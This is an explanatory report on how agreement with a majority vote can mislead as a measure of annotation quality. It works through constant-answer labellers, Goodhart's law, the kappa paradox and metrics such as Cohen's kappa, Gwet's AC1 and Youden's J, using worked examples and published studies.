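# How agreement with a majority vote can fail as a measure of annotation quality, and which metrics guard against it

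## What majority-vote agreement measures

Data annotation is the labeling of raw data, most often to train or test a machine-learning model. An annotator, who may be a person or a program, looks at an item such as a comment or a photograph and picks a label from a fixed list. Annotation quality is how well those labels capture what the people running the project want to measure. A common way to judge an annotator is to have several others label the same items and count how often the annotator chose the label that most of them chose. Much of this method's appeal is that it requires no answer key, but it can be badly misleading. For example, when most items deserve the same label, an annotator can score well by always choosing that label without looking at the items.

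### How several labels become one

Annotators misread, get tired and click the wrong button, so a single label is weak evidence. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to collect more than one label per item and then combine them into one. The simplest method is the majority vote, which gives each item the label that the most annotators chose.

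A majority vote can be more accurate than a single annotator. Suppose each annotator picks the right one of two labels 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. With three annotators, the majority is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which is 89.6% of the time. With five annotators, it is right 94.2% of the time. The gain shrinks if annotators make mistakes on the same items. Majority voting also treats all annotators as equally skilled, as Klie and colleagues point out, and crowds of online workers rarely are. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) goes further and calls it a fallacy to treat annotators as "noisy sensors" whose disagreements are only errors to remove.

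The label that wins a majority vote may have half the votes or fewer. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues, 2026), eight workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, marked each Reddit submission as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. With three labels, four of the eight votes can win, but the study kept only submissions on which at least five workers agreed. Other projects require unanimity or send ties to an extra annotator, often an expert.

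If an annotator labelled *n* items and matched the majority label on *k* of them, their accuracy against the majority vote, or majority agreement, is *k*/*n*. Some projects exclude the annotator's own vote when computing the majority. The label an annotator is compared against is called the reference label. Here it is the majority label, but it can also be one expert's judgement or an answer the project already knows.

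Known answers are scarce, though. As Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in a footnote to *Data Annotation as Measurement*, nobody would need to annotate if the true label were available for every item. Experts can produce "gold" labels for a small part of the data, and teams often use the majority label as a "silver" label for the rest. Any project that collects several labels per item can use the majority label this way, whatever the subject and even when no true answer exists.

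### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if that result is correct. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy every morning is reliable but not valid.

Agreement between annotators is evidence that labels are reliable, but it is weak support for concluding that they are good. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes the usual assumption that data are reliable when several annotators agree on the labels to a degree that suits the study. Klie and colleagues explain that projects measure reliability and infer validity from it because nobody can observe validity directly, even though reliability is necessary for validity and does not guarantee it.

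Suppose five annotators must flag personal attacks in the comments on a news site. The guidelines are short, and all five understand "attack" to mean swearing. They flag "damn good point, thanks" and let through "people like you shouldn't have children". All five match the majority every time, so they each score 100%. A sixth annotator who has understood the rule then joins, loses a point on each comment of this kind, and ranks last despite being the best annotator on the team.

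Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people from annotation teams, note that agreement can mislead when annotators share a flawed assumption or misinterpret an ambiguous instruction in the same way. They also trace annotation problems to five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. Only error is clearly the annotator's fault, yet a mismatch with the majority lowers the agreement score equally, whatever its source. Low agreement therefore does not prove that the labels are poor, particularly on a subjective task. James (2026) concludes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that agreement indicates reliability in a given context and is not an absolute measure of quality.

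### How researchers use agreement

Klie and colleagues read 591 papers that introduced text datasets, drawn from the main publication venues in language processing. In 298 of them, people had annotated or written the data. Of those, 156 papers (52%) reported some measure of agreement, by far the most common quality check. Only 18% estimated an error rate by inspecting labels, and 9% mixed in control items, whose answers were known in advance. When a project had several labels to merge, majority voting was the most common stated method (34%), followed by manual curation (14%). In 46% of cases, the paper did not make the method clear. Two papers used a statistical model that weights annotators by their estimated skill.

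The survey also turned up a good deal of careless use:

- About half the time (52%), authors printed an agreement value with no interpretation or comment.
- Some who did comment called values below 0.3 "reasonable", or took a verbal scale made for one coefficient and applied it to another.
- Of 91 agreement values that came from only part of a dataset, 47 rested on 200 items or fewer. Klie and colleagues recommend about 500. They found no paper that gave a confidence interval.
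- Around 11% of the papers that measured agreement relied on percent agreement alone.

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Klie and colleagues discourage it because it gives skewed results when one label is much more common than the others, and because it doesn't correct for matches that happen by chance. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa do correct for chance. Accuracy against the majority vote has the same two weaknesses as percent agreement, since it is calculated the same way but with the merged label in place of the second annotator's.

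These figures probably make the field's practices look better than they are. The sample leans towards popular datasets from selective venues, and Klie and colleagues call their numbers an optimistic estimate, although authors may also have run checks they didn't report. One researcher coded all 591 papers, with several rounds of checking, so the survey has no agreement figure for its own coding.

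### From reporting the score to acting on it

An agreement score affects the labels it is supposed to describe when a manager uses it to choose or pay annotators, or trains a model to match the majority. A score that is only published describes the dataset without changing anyone's labels. Among the 298 papers with human annotators, 13% reported removing people who delivered poor work and 4% reported extra pay of some kind. Klie and colleagues warn that annotators may game the targets tied to such payments.

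The Brexit project used majority-vote agreement both to report annotation quality and to screen workers. Its headline figure, 0.804, is the proportion of annotations that match the majority label. Two early batches had scored 0.746 and 0.710, well below the 0.798 that the team expected from pilot runs. The team found that a few prolific workers were labelling at random or by a fixed rule, without reading. Rizoiu and colleagues then scored each worker against the majority of the other workers, flagged anyone below 0.25 as malicious and had those submissions annotated again. Agreement in the two batches rose to 0.87 and 0.91. From then on, they admitted only workers who had scored at least 0.5 over 20 or more annotations.

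The low score was useful here because it led the team to workers who were not reading. The later rise in agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the people who disagree most tends to raise agreement whether or not they were right. Also, 77.9% of submissions in the finished dataset are labeled "neither", so a worker who always gave that answer would probably have met the 0.5 threshold.

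### Goodhart's law

This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure of money with the steadiest link to national income. By 1975 many of those links had broken, and in most countries the break was worst for the measure the bank had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". His later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the version that most people now quote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target,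 it ceases to be a good measure."

Annotators who match the majority tend to read carefully. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which this kind of link between a metric, *M*, and a goal, *G*, can fail. It describes a regulator who keeps whatever has *M* above some cut-off. A list of approved workers with a minimum score applies the same rule.

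*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If *M* equals *G* plus random error, selecting for high *M* also selects for lucky errors. Suppose 200 equally good annotators each label 50 comments, and each matches the reference 85% of the time in the long run. About nine of them will match on at least 47 comments (94%) by luck. If a manager hires those nine, their agreement will fall back to about 85% on the next batch. This happens with every imperfect metric, but the harm is mild because, where annotators do differ in skill, the ones selected are still better than average.

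Selecting for high agreement can also push a project into a range where agreement no longer predicts quality, which is the *extremal* variant. A pilot study might find that annotators who match the majority 85% of the time do better work than those who match it 65% of the time. The manager then requires 98%. At that level, the few remaining mismatches may be mostly on hard comments, such as coded insults that the majority missed, and the requirement excludes the annotators who caught them.

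In the *causal* variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link. A manager could raise agreement by showing annotators how others have voted before they answer, but the extra matches would come from copying and the labels would be no better. Dropping disputed items also raises agreement. In the Brexit data, it rose from 0.740 to 0.804 when Rizoiu and colleagues removed the submissions on which fewer than five workers agreed. It was sensible to remove submissions they considered ambiguous, but doing so did not make the workers more careful.

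Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with their own goals. Annotators who are paid for matching the majority earn the most by predicting what the others will say, even when the guidelines call for a different answer. If the others nearly always say "acceptable", the easiest way to match them is to say "acceptable" too and move on to the next comment.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the metric further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal. Long tails favour the strong form, because they make very large gaps, such as a high score for an annotator who has read nothing, less rare.

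### Two labellers and a thousand comments

A small example can quantify that gap. A website has 1,000 comments to check against its rules, of which 900 are acceptable and 100 are violating according to the reference labels. "Acceptable" is the dominant class, the label that most items carry. The prevalence of violating comments, their share of the whole, is 10%.

Two annotators label the set. The careful labeller reads every comment and correctly labels 80 of the 100 violating comments and 810 of the 900 acceptable ones. The constant labeller marks all 1,000 comments acceptable without reading any.

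Until the section on building the reference label, we assume that the reference is correct for all 1,000 comments, so any fault found before then comes from the score rather than from errors in the reference.

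## When the same answer every time beats careful work

The constant labeller matches the reference on 900 of the 1,000 comments (90.0%), and the careful labeller matches it on 890 (89.0%). By this measure the constant labeller is the better annotator, even though they read none of the comments and a website that relied on their labels would never remove one.

The two labellers differ only on the 170 comments that the careful labeller flags as violating. The careful labeller is right on 80 of these and the constant labeller is right on the other 90, so the careful labeller ends up with ten fewer matches.

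### The winning condition

Let *p* be the prevalence of violating comments, *r* the share of violating comments that an annotator catches, and *s* the share of acceptable comments that they clear. The annotator's score is *pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*, and the constant labeller's is 1 − *p*. The constant labeller wins when

*pr* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*).

The left side is the share of all comments that the annotator flags correctly, and the right side is the share they flag incorrectly. An annotator therefore scores lower than the constant answer whenever more than half of their flags are wrong. In the example, the two sides are 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

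The result depends heavily on prevalence, even if the careful labeller's skill stays the same:

| Prevalence of violating comments | Constant labeller | Careful labeller | Share of careful labeller's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% | 89.5% | 30% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 47% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 67% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 85.0% | 89% |

The two tie when one comment in nine (11.1%) is violating. When 10% are violating, the careful labeller would score higher if they cleared just over 91.1% of acceptable comments instead of 90%. When 1% are violating, they would have to clear about 99.2%, which few people could manage on comments that need any judgement.

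Weather forecasters met this problem in the nineteenth century. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts in 1884, of which 96.6% were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct, without "any study of the meteorological record". Finley had forecast tornadoes 100 times and been right 28 times, so his false alarms outnumbered his hits. Yet his forecasts carried information, because tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings and less than 1% of his "no tornado" forecasts.

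Researchers now call this the accuracy paradox. A less accurate model may have greater predictive power than a more accurate one (Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno, 2014, *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful*).

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues at Meta, 2025) compares two "judges", the models or people that check a language model's responses. Of 1,000 responses, 83 broke a safety rule. One judge caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, for an accuracy of 84.7%. The other caught 47 and raised 69 false alarms, for 89.5%. Passing every response would have scored 91.7%, so accuracy ranks the three options in the reverse order of how many violations they catch. Collot and colleagues prefer the first judge, which has the higher balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on violating and safe responses. A team that has to review every false alarm by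 hand might still choose the second.

### The incentive to suppress rare labels

An annotator who wants a high score will give each comment the label most likely to match the reference. With two labels, that means flagging a comment only when the flag is more likely to be right than wrong. The careful labeller's flags are right 47% of the time, so they would score higher by flagging nothing. They can tell the two kinds of comment apart, since they are eight times as likely to flag a violating comment as an acceptable one, but many of their flags are wrong because acceptable comments are nine times as common.

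In practice, some flags are more likely to be right than others. Suppose 60 of the 170 flags are for blatant abuse, and 55 of those are right. The other 110 are for veiled insults, and only 25 of those are right. If the annotator keeps only the flags for blatant abuse, their score rises from 89.0% to 95.0%, while the number of violations they catch falls from 80 to 55. They still read every comment and comfortably beat the constant labeller, but they let through every veiled insult, which may be what the website most needed a careful reader to find.

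The second comparison by Collot and colleagues shows the same trade-off. Out of 1,000 responses, 200 belonged to the class that the judges were looking for, so answering "no" every time would score 80%. One judge flagged 70 responses and was right about 50, while the other flagged 40 and was right about all of them. The second judge had the higher accuracy, 84% against 83%, although it found fewer of the 200.

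Giving the same answer every time is also tempting because it saves time. At a prevalence of 20%, the careful labeller matches the majority on 88% of comments and the constant labeller on 80%. If reading and judging a comment takes ten seconds and clicking "acceptable" takes one, a thousand comments take 2 hours 47 minutes to label carefully and 17 minutes to label without reading. The careful labeller works two and a half hours longer for 80 more matches. Whether that is worth it to them depends on how the project pays.

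An annotator who could reproduce the majority vote on every comment would score 100%, ten points more than the constant labeller in the example. But that takes good evidence about each comment, and giving a constant answer is an easier substitute when the evidence is weak or takes too much effort to gather. If everyone gives the same constant answer, the majority vote is constant too, and they all score 100%. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) notes that when people earn money for matching one another, they can all submit the same report and each receive the maximum payment.

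A project's own rules can push annotators toward giving the same answer every time. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments, and told them to answer "No" if it was unclear whether a comment was hateful or sarcastic. The models answered "No" to sarcasm 96.4% of the time. People labelled 500 of the comments and found 46 hateful and 35 sarcastic. On average, the models missed 79.9% of the hateful ones and 75.0% of the sarcastic ones. The fallback rule can't be the whole explanation, since Claude marked 33 comments as sarcastic under the same instructions and Gemini marked two. But Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) warn in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that coding every unclear text as a "no" may raise agreement while making the labels less valid.

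### More than two labels

When there are many possible labels, a constant labeller who always picks the most common one scores that label's share of the items. The constant labeller beats any annotator whose mistakes on items in that class outnumber their correct labels in all the other classes combined.

It is easy to underestimate this score by assuming that an annotator with no information would do no better than a random guess. The 500 comments that people labelled for Pramanik and colleagues show how far apart the two can be:

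| Question | Number of labels | Random guess | Commonest label | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 8 | 12.5% | Other | 58.2% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 33.3% | Neutral | 63.2% |
| Hateful? | 2 | 50.0% | No | 90.8% |
| Sarcastic? | 2 | 50.0% | No | 93.0% |

An annotator who scored 60% on the eight topics would be well above the 12.5% expected from random guessing, but less than two points above the score from always choosing the most common topic.

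Having more labels to choose from also changes which answers are worth suppressing, because the most likely label may have less than a 50% chance of being right. For example, an annotator reading a comment about a football club's debts might think there is a 40% chance that the reference label is "Other", 35% that it is "Economy" and 25% that it is "Sports". Choosing "Other" gives the best chance of agreement, even though the annotator thinks the comment probably belongs to one of the two specific topics.

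Exact matching also treats every mistake as equally bad. Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno re-examined a competition in which programs used recordings of brain activity to work out which of five videos a person was watching. The winner was right 68.0% of the time, but the researchers would have given first place to an entry that was right 62.2% of the time. That entry's wrong answers were mostly still in the right category of video, short or long, so its answers revealed more about what the person was watching.

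A project that uses a rating scale may give credit for near misses, since they matter less than wide ones. This can make giving the same rating every time look even better. Suppose 100 chatbot answers have these reference ratings on a scale from 1 to 5: 5 answers are rated 1, 10 are rated 2, 20 are rated 3, 45 are rated 4 and 20 are rated 5. An annotator who rates every answer 4 matches the reference exactly 45% of the time. If the project counts any rating within one point as a match, the same annotator scores 85%.

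Some projects may instead penalize annotators by how far their rating is from the reference rating. An annotator who gives the same rating every time then does best with the median reference rating if the penalty is the distance, or with the rating nearest the mean if the penalty is the distance squared. Squared distance also encourages hedging. An annotator who thinks an answer is equally likely to deserve a 1 or a 5 faces an average penalty of 8 for choosing either, but only 4 for choosing a 3, which they are sure is wrong.

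### Compute the constant answer's score first

An agreement figure is easier to interpret if the reader first calculates the best score an annotator could get without looking at the items. For exact matching, this is the share of the most common reference label among the items the annotator was given. Adding random flags doesn't raise the score. In the running example, an annotator who flags a random 10% of comments, matching the true prevalence, scores only about 82%.

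The count should come from the same batch as the agreement figure, because prevalence can vary between batches. The count can also change how a published result should be interpreted. The Brexit project's headline agreement of 0.804 is only slightly above the score of about 0.78 that a worker would have got on the finished dataset by answering "neither" every time.

A fixed pass mark of 85% is useless as a check on effort if more than 85% of items carry the same label. In the running example, both labellers would pass. A 90% mark would be worse, because the constant labeller would pass and the careful one would fail. No pass mark on this score alone can admit the careful labeller and exclude the constant one.

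Nakamura and colleagues, three doctoral students, independently coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In four of the 14 tasks, fewer than 14% of their labels were positive, so answering "no" every time would have matched more than 86% of them. The three coders agreed between 85% and 90% of the time on these tasks, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.37 to 0.43. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often the annotators use each label. On another task with similar raw agreement (88%), alpha was 0.73.

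These coders were reading the texts, so a low alpha doesn't prove that an annotator is careless. Nakamura and colleagues add that, with only 100 texts and few positives, one different label can change alpha a lot.

The gap can be even wider when the annotators are language models. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models to judge chatbot responses to 356 requests. Of these requests, 300 asked for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 concerned violence, crime and similar harms. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe and whether it refused the request. The team then had the requests and responses translated from English into five other languages, and measured how often each judge gave the same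 answer across languages and how often the six judges agreed with one another.

| What the study compared | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| One judge (Command-A) across six languages: is the advice safe? | 98.67% | 0.09 |
| Six judges, advice in Telugu: did the chatbot refuse? | 99.19% | 0.05 |
| Six judges, advice in English: is it safe? | 73.77% | −0.04 |
| Six judges, violence and crime in English: did the chatbot refuse? | 95.47% | 0.90 |

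Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute the high raw agreement and near-zero alpha to judges giving the same dominant label. The chatbot almost never refused to give advice, so a judge could match the others by always answering "no". Refusals were common among the requests about violence and crime, so judges could agree as often as they did there only by identifying the same refusals. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in three other models. They agreed often in a category called "Resource" because they labelled nearly every answer "False", but a low Cohen's kappa showed that they did not agree on which answers deserved "True".

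Despite 73.77% agreement on whether the English advice was safe, the judges disagreed about what counted as safe. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the others were more lenient. The study had no answer key, so alpha can show that the judges disagreed but not which of them were right. Alpha is also unstable when one label is very rare. Raw agreement on whether the chatbot had refused to give advice was 99.77% in both English and Arabic, but alpha was 0.40 in one language and 0.60 in the other. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both raw agreement and a chance-corrected coefficient.

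## Choosing metrics that expose a constant answer

The simplest way to expose a constant answer is to score each class separately. The careful labeller correctly labels 80% of violating comments and 90% of acceptable ones, which gives per-class recalls of 0.80 and 0.90. The constant labeller's recalls are 0 and 1. A project that required a recall of at least 0.5 on violating comments would keep the careful labeller and drop the constant one.

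Annotators are harder to rank by two recalls than by a single score, since one annotator may catch more violations while another raises fewer false alarms. Most common metrics therefore combine the recalls, or the counts used to compute them, into one score. Some of these scores can still be high for an annotator who always gives the same answer.

### Both labellers on every metric

Each metric uses only four counts. TP and FN are the numbers of violating comments that the annotator flags and misses. FP and TN are the numbers of acceptable comments that the annotator flags and clears. The careful labeller has TP = 80, FN = 20, FP = 90 and TN = 810, and the constant labeller has TP = 0, FN = 100, FP = 0 and TN = 900. In the formulas, *a* is the accuracy, or observed agreement, and *e* and *γ* are two estimates of chance agreement.

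| Metric | Formula | Careful | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (*a*) | (TP + TN) / all items | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Recall on violating items | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Recall on acceptable items | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.90 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the two recalls | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | sum of the two recalls − 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*) | 0.53 | 0 |
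| Scott's pi | as kappa, with pooled label shares | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.56 | undefined |
| F1 on violating items | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.59 | 0 |
| F1 on acceptable items | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0.936 | 0.947 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (*a* − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*) | 0.856 | 0.890 |

The constant labeller scores higher on accuracy, F1 for acceptable comments and AC1. They also have perfect recall on acceptable comments, which is why that figure is useless without recall on the other class.

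With two labels, any constant answer has a balanced accuracy of 0.50, whatever the prevalence. Random flagging also averages 0.50, because an annotator who flags 30% of comments at random has an expected recall of 0.30 for the flagged class and 0.70 for the unflagged class. With more than two labels, balanced accuracy is the average recall over all the classes, so a constant answer scores one divided by the number of classes. In the Bengali study by Pramanik and colleagues, always choosing the most common of eight topics was 58.2% accurate, but its balanced accuracy would be 12.5%. Youden's J rescales two-class balanced accuracy so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect.

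F1 combines recall with precision, the share of an annotator's flags that are right (80 of 170 for the careful labeller). It leaves out items the annotator correctly left unflagged, so the result depends on which class counts as positive. A team that coded "acceptable" as the positive class would rank the constant labeller first. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two classes, and is 0.76 for the careful labeller and 0.47 for the constant one.

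The Matthews coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two sets of labels coded as 0 and 1. If one set never varies, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and software often prints 0.

### Kappa, step by step

Cohen's kappa asks how far two sets of labels agree beyond what their label shares alone would produce. For the careful labeller and the reference:

1. Observed agreement is *a* = 0.89.
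2. The careful labeller flags 17% of comments and the reference marks 10% as violating. If the two were unrelated, both would say "violating" on 0.17 × 0.10 = 1.7% of comments and both would say "acceptable" on 0.83 × 0.90 = 74.7%. Together these give *e* = 0.764.
3. Kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.126 / 0.236 = 0.53.

The constant labeller says "acceptable" every time, so *e* = 1 × 0.90 = 0.90. Observed agreement is also 0.90, which makes kappa 0.

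Scott's pi averages the two label shares instead of keeping them separate. The average share of "violating" labels across the constant labeller and the majority vote is 5%, so expected agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. This is just above the observed 0.90, so the score is slightly negative. For two complete sets of binary labels, Krippendorff's alpha is Scott's pi with a correction for sample size. With 1,000 comments, the two scores are the same to two decimal places.

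### The kappa paradox

The previous section described studies with high raw agreement but a chance-corrected coefficient near zero. Researchers call this the kappa paradox, and it gets worse as one class becomes rarer. In the table, the careful labeller's recalls stay at 0.80 and 0.90, and only the prevalence of violating comments changes.

| Prevalence | Careful: J | Careful: kappa | Careful: AC1 | Constant: AC1 |
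|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

At 1% prevalence, the careful labeller agrees with the reference on 89.9% of comments, but chance alone would give 88.5%, so the agreement rate shows little of the labeller's skill.

The fall in kappa partly reflects a real problem with the labels, though. At 1% prevalence, only about 7% of this labeller's flags are right, which is too few for a moderator who has to act on them. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, consider the complaints about kappa exaggerated, partly because any reasonable measure has to depend on both agreement and prevalence.

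The paradox is more misleading when people describe the values in words. On the scale of Landis and Koch, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and 0.20 or less is "slight", so the same annotator would go from substantial to slight as violations became rarer. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their cut-offs were arbitrary.

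### The case for AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet devised AC1 to avoid the paradox. In Vach and Gerke's account, his reasoning assumes that annotators are certain about some items and guess on the rest by flipping a fair coin. When at least one of them guesses, they agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of items on which anyone guessed.

Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from the labels, treating an even split between the two labels as a possible sign of guessing and a lopsided split as a sign of certainty. If *π* is the average share of "violating" labels, the estimated share of guessed items is 4*π*(1 − *π*), and chance agreement is half of that, *γ* = 2*π*(1 − *π*).

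For the careful labeller:

1. The average share is *π* = (0.17 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.135.
2. Chance agreement is *γ* = 2 × 0.135 × 0.865 = 0.234.
3. AC1 is (0.89 − 0.234) / (1 − 0.234) = 0.856.

For the constant labeller, *π* = 0.05 and *γ* = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.890.

AC1 has advantages when both annotators are known to be doing the task. Its chance term cannot exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, so a rare class does not pull the score towards zero. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, compared the two coefficients on diagnoses of 12 personality disorders. Four pairs of clinicians agreed on between 84% and 100%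 of patients, depending on the pair and the disorder. Kappa ranged from 0 to 1, while AC1 stayed between 0.752 and 1. The study concludes that AC1 is the better coefficient for this work.

In that study, two clinicians each assessed the same ten patients for dependent personality disorder. One diagnosed it in a single patient and the other in nobody, giving 90% agreement, a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.890. These scores match the constant labeller's because the proportions are the same. The clinician who diagnosed nobody had interviewed the patients and may well have been right, but AC1 would have been just as high if they had recorded the same answers without an interview.

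The coin-flipping model explains why. In the running example, the constant labeller read none of the comments, but their labels look like those of someone who is nearly always certain, so the formula puts the share of guessed comments at 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 19%.

The constant labeller can score higher than the careful labeller on AC1 even when it scores lower on accuracy. If 12% of comments are violating, the careful labeller has higher accuracy (88.8% versus 88.0%) but lower AC1 (0.849 versus 0.865).

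Vach and Gerke observe that *γ* equals the probability that two unrelated annotators with the same label shares would *disagree*. That probability falls as one label becomes dominant, so AC1 rises for any fixed level of agreement. In their most extreme example, two raters each call 90% of cases positive and agree on 80%. This is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, because the raters never call the same case negative. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 has another use, but they reject it as a substitute for kappa and object to applying the Landis and Koch scale to it. On that scale, the constant labeller's 0.890 would be "almost perfect".

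### When an annotator never varies

Kappa is uninformative when one annotator gives every item the same label, because it is then 0 no matter how often the other annotator agrees. If both annotators give every item the same label, kappa is zero divided by zero, and papers report this case differently. Wongpakaran and colleagues report 1.000 for pairs who agreed that no patient had a disorder. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports 0.00 for a feature on which two raters agreed about all 14 models. *Whose Safety?* (2026) calls kappa undefined for a sample in which one set of labels is constant by design, and reports raw agreement and AC1 instead.

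*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) relied on the same two figures. The study used the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to find and classify 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI. Two researchers then independently marked samples of the model's labels as correct or incorrect. Kappa was exactly zero on three features.

| What the model had labelled | Labels checked | Researchers agreed on | Kappa | AC1 | Correct after discussion |
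|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was affected | 14 | 12 | 0.000 | 0.835 | 13 |
| The post's objective | 12 | 9 | 0.000 | 0.680 | 11 |
| How severe the harm seemed | 8 | 7 | 0.000 | 0.858 | 8 |

Rowe and colleagues explain that in these samples one annotator chose the dominant label every time. The other must therefore have rejected two, three and one of the model's labels in the three samples, respectively. The researchers discount the kappa values of zero as a product of the kappa paradox, and take raw agreement and AC1 as signs of strong reliability at every stage of the project.

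They are right that a kappa of 0 does not show careless work, since even an attentive reader would get it if every label seemed correct. But AC1 can't show careful work either, because someone who clicked "correct" without reading would have produced the same AC1 values of 0.835, 0.680 and 0.858. These samples show that the researchers had few objections to the model's labels, and that only two of the six objections remained after discussion. They don't show whether both researchers would notice the same bad label, because there was no label that both rejected. Including some deliberately wrong labels as control items would have tested that.

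The study's larger samples are more informative. The researchers checked whether 100 of the model's summaries were factual and agreed on 92, with a kappa of 0.292 and an AC1 of 0.910. These figures imply that both researchers rejected the same two summaries and that only one of them rejected each of eight others. AC1 was therefore 0.91 even though they agreed on only two of the ten summaries that either of them rejected. That is weak evidence of reliability if the check is meant to find bad summaries.

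### Why J suits comparisons between models

Much annotation now serves to compare AI models, for example by the share of their responses that break a safety rule. Collot and colleagues argue that J is the natural measure of a judge for this purpose. If a share *x* of responses are violating, the share that a judge flags is

*y* = (recall on violating) × *x* + (false-alarm rate) × (1 − *x*).

The false-alarm rate is one minus the recall on acceptable items. If the true shares for two models differ by Δ*x*, the measured shares differ by

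Δ*y* = (recall on violating − false-alarm rate) × Δ*x* = J × Δ*x*.

Suppose the careful labeller judges one model that breaks the rules 10% of the time and another that does so 20% of the time. The labeller flags 17% of the first model's responses and 24% of the second's, so the measured gap is seven points instead of the true ten. The constant labeller flags nothing from either model, so it measures no gap.

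A team that knows the judge's recalls can correct the distortion. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a correction from epidemiology, which adds the recall on acceptable items to the flagged share, subtracts 1 and divides by J. For the careful labeller at 10% prevalence, this gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.10, the true share. A constant labeller has a J of zero, so the correction is impossible. A small J makes the corrected figure unstable, because dividing by it magnifies sampling error.

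The choice of metric also affects which of two working judges a team picks. In the earlier example from Collot and colleagues, where 8.3% of responses were violations, the judge that caught more violations had a J of 0.61 and a balanced accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.49 and 0.75 for the more cautious judge. The more cautious judge scored higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, and would also score higher on kappa (0.42 to 0.38). J and kappa would therefore favor different judges, although both would expose a constant answer.

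J and accuracy give different results because they weight false alarms differently. With 83 violating responses and 917 acceptable ones, catching one more violation raises J as much as about 11 extra false alarms lower it. The first judge caught 16 more violations but raised 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra catch. This increases J but reduces accuracy, which counts every error equally.

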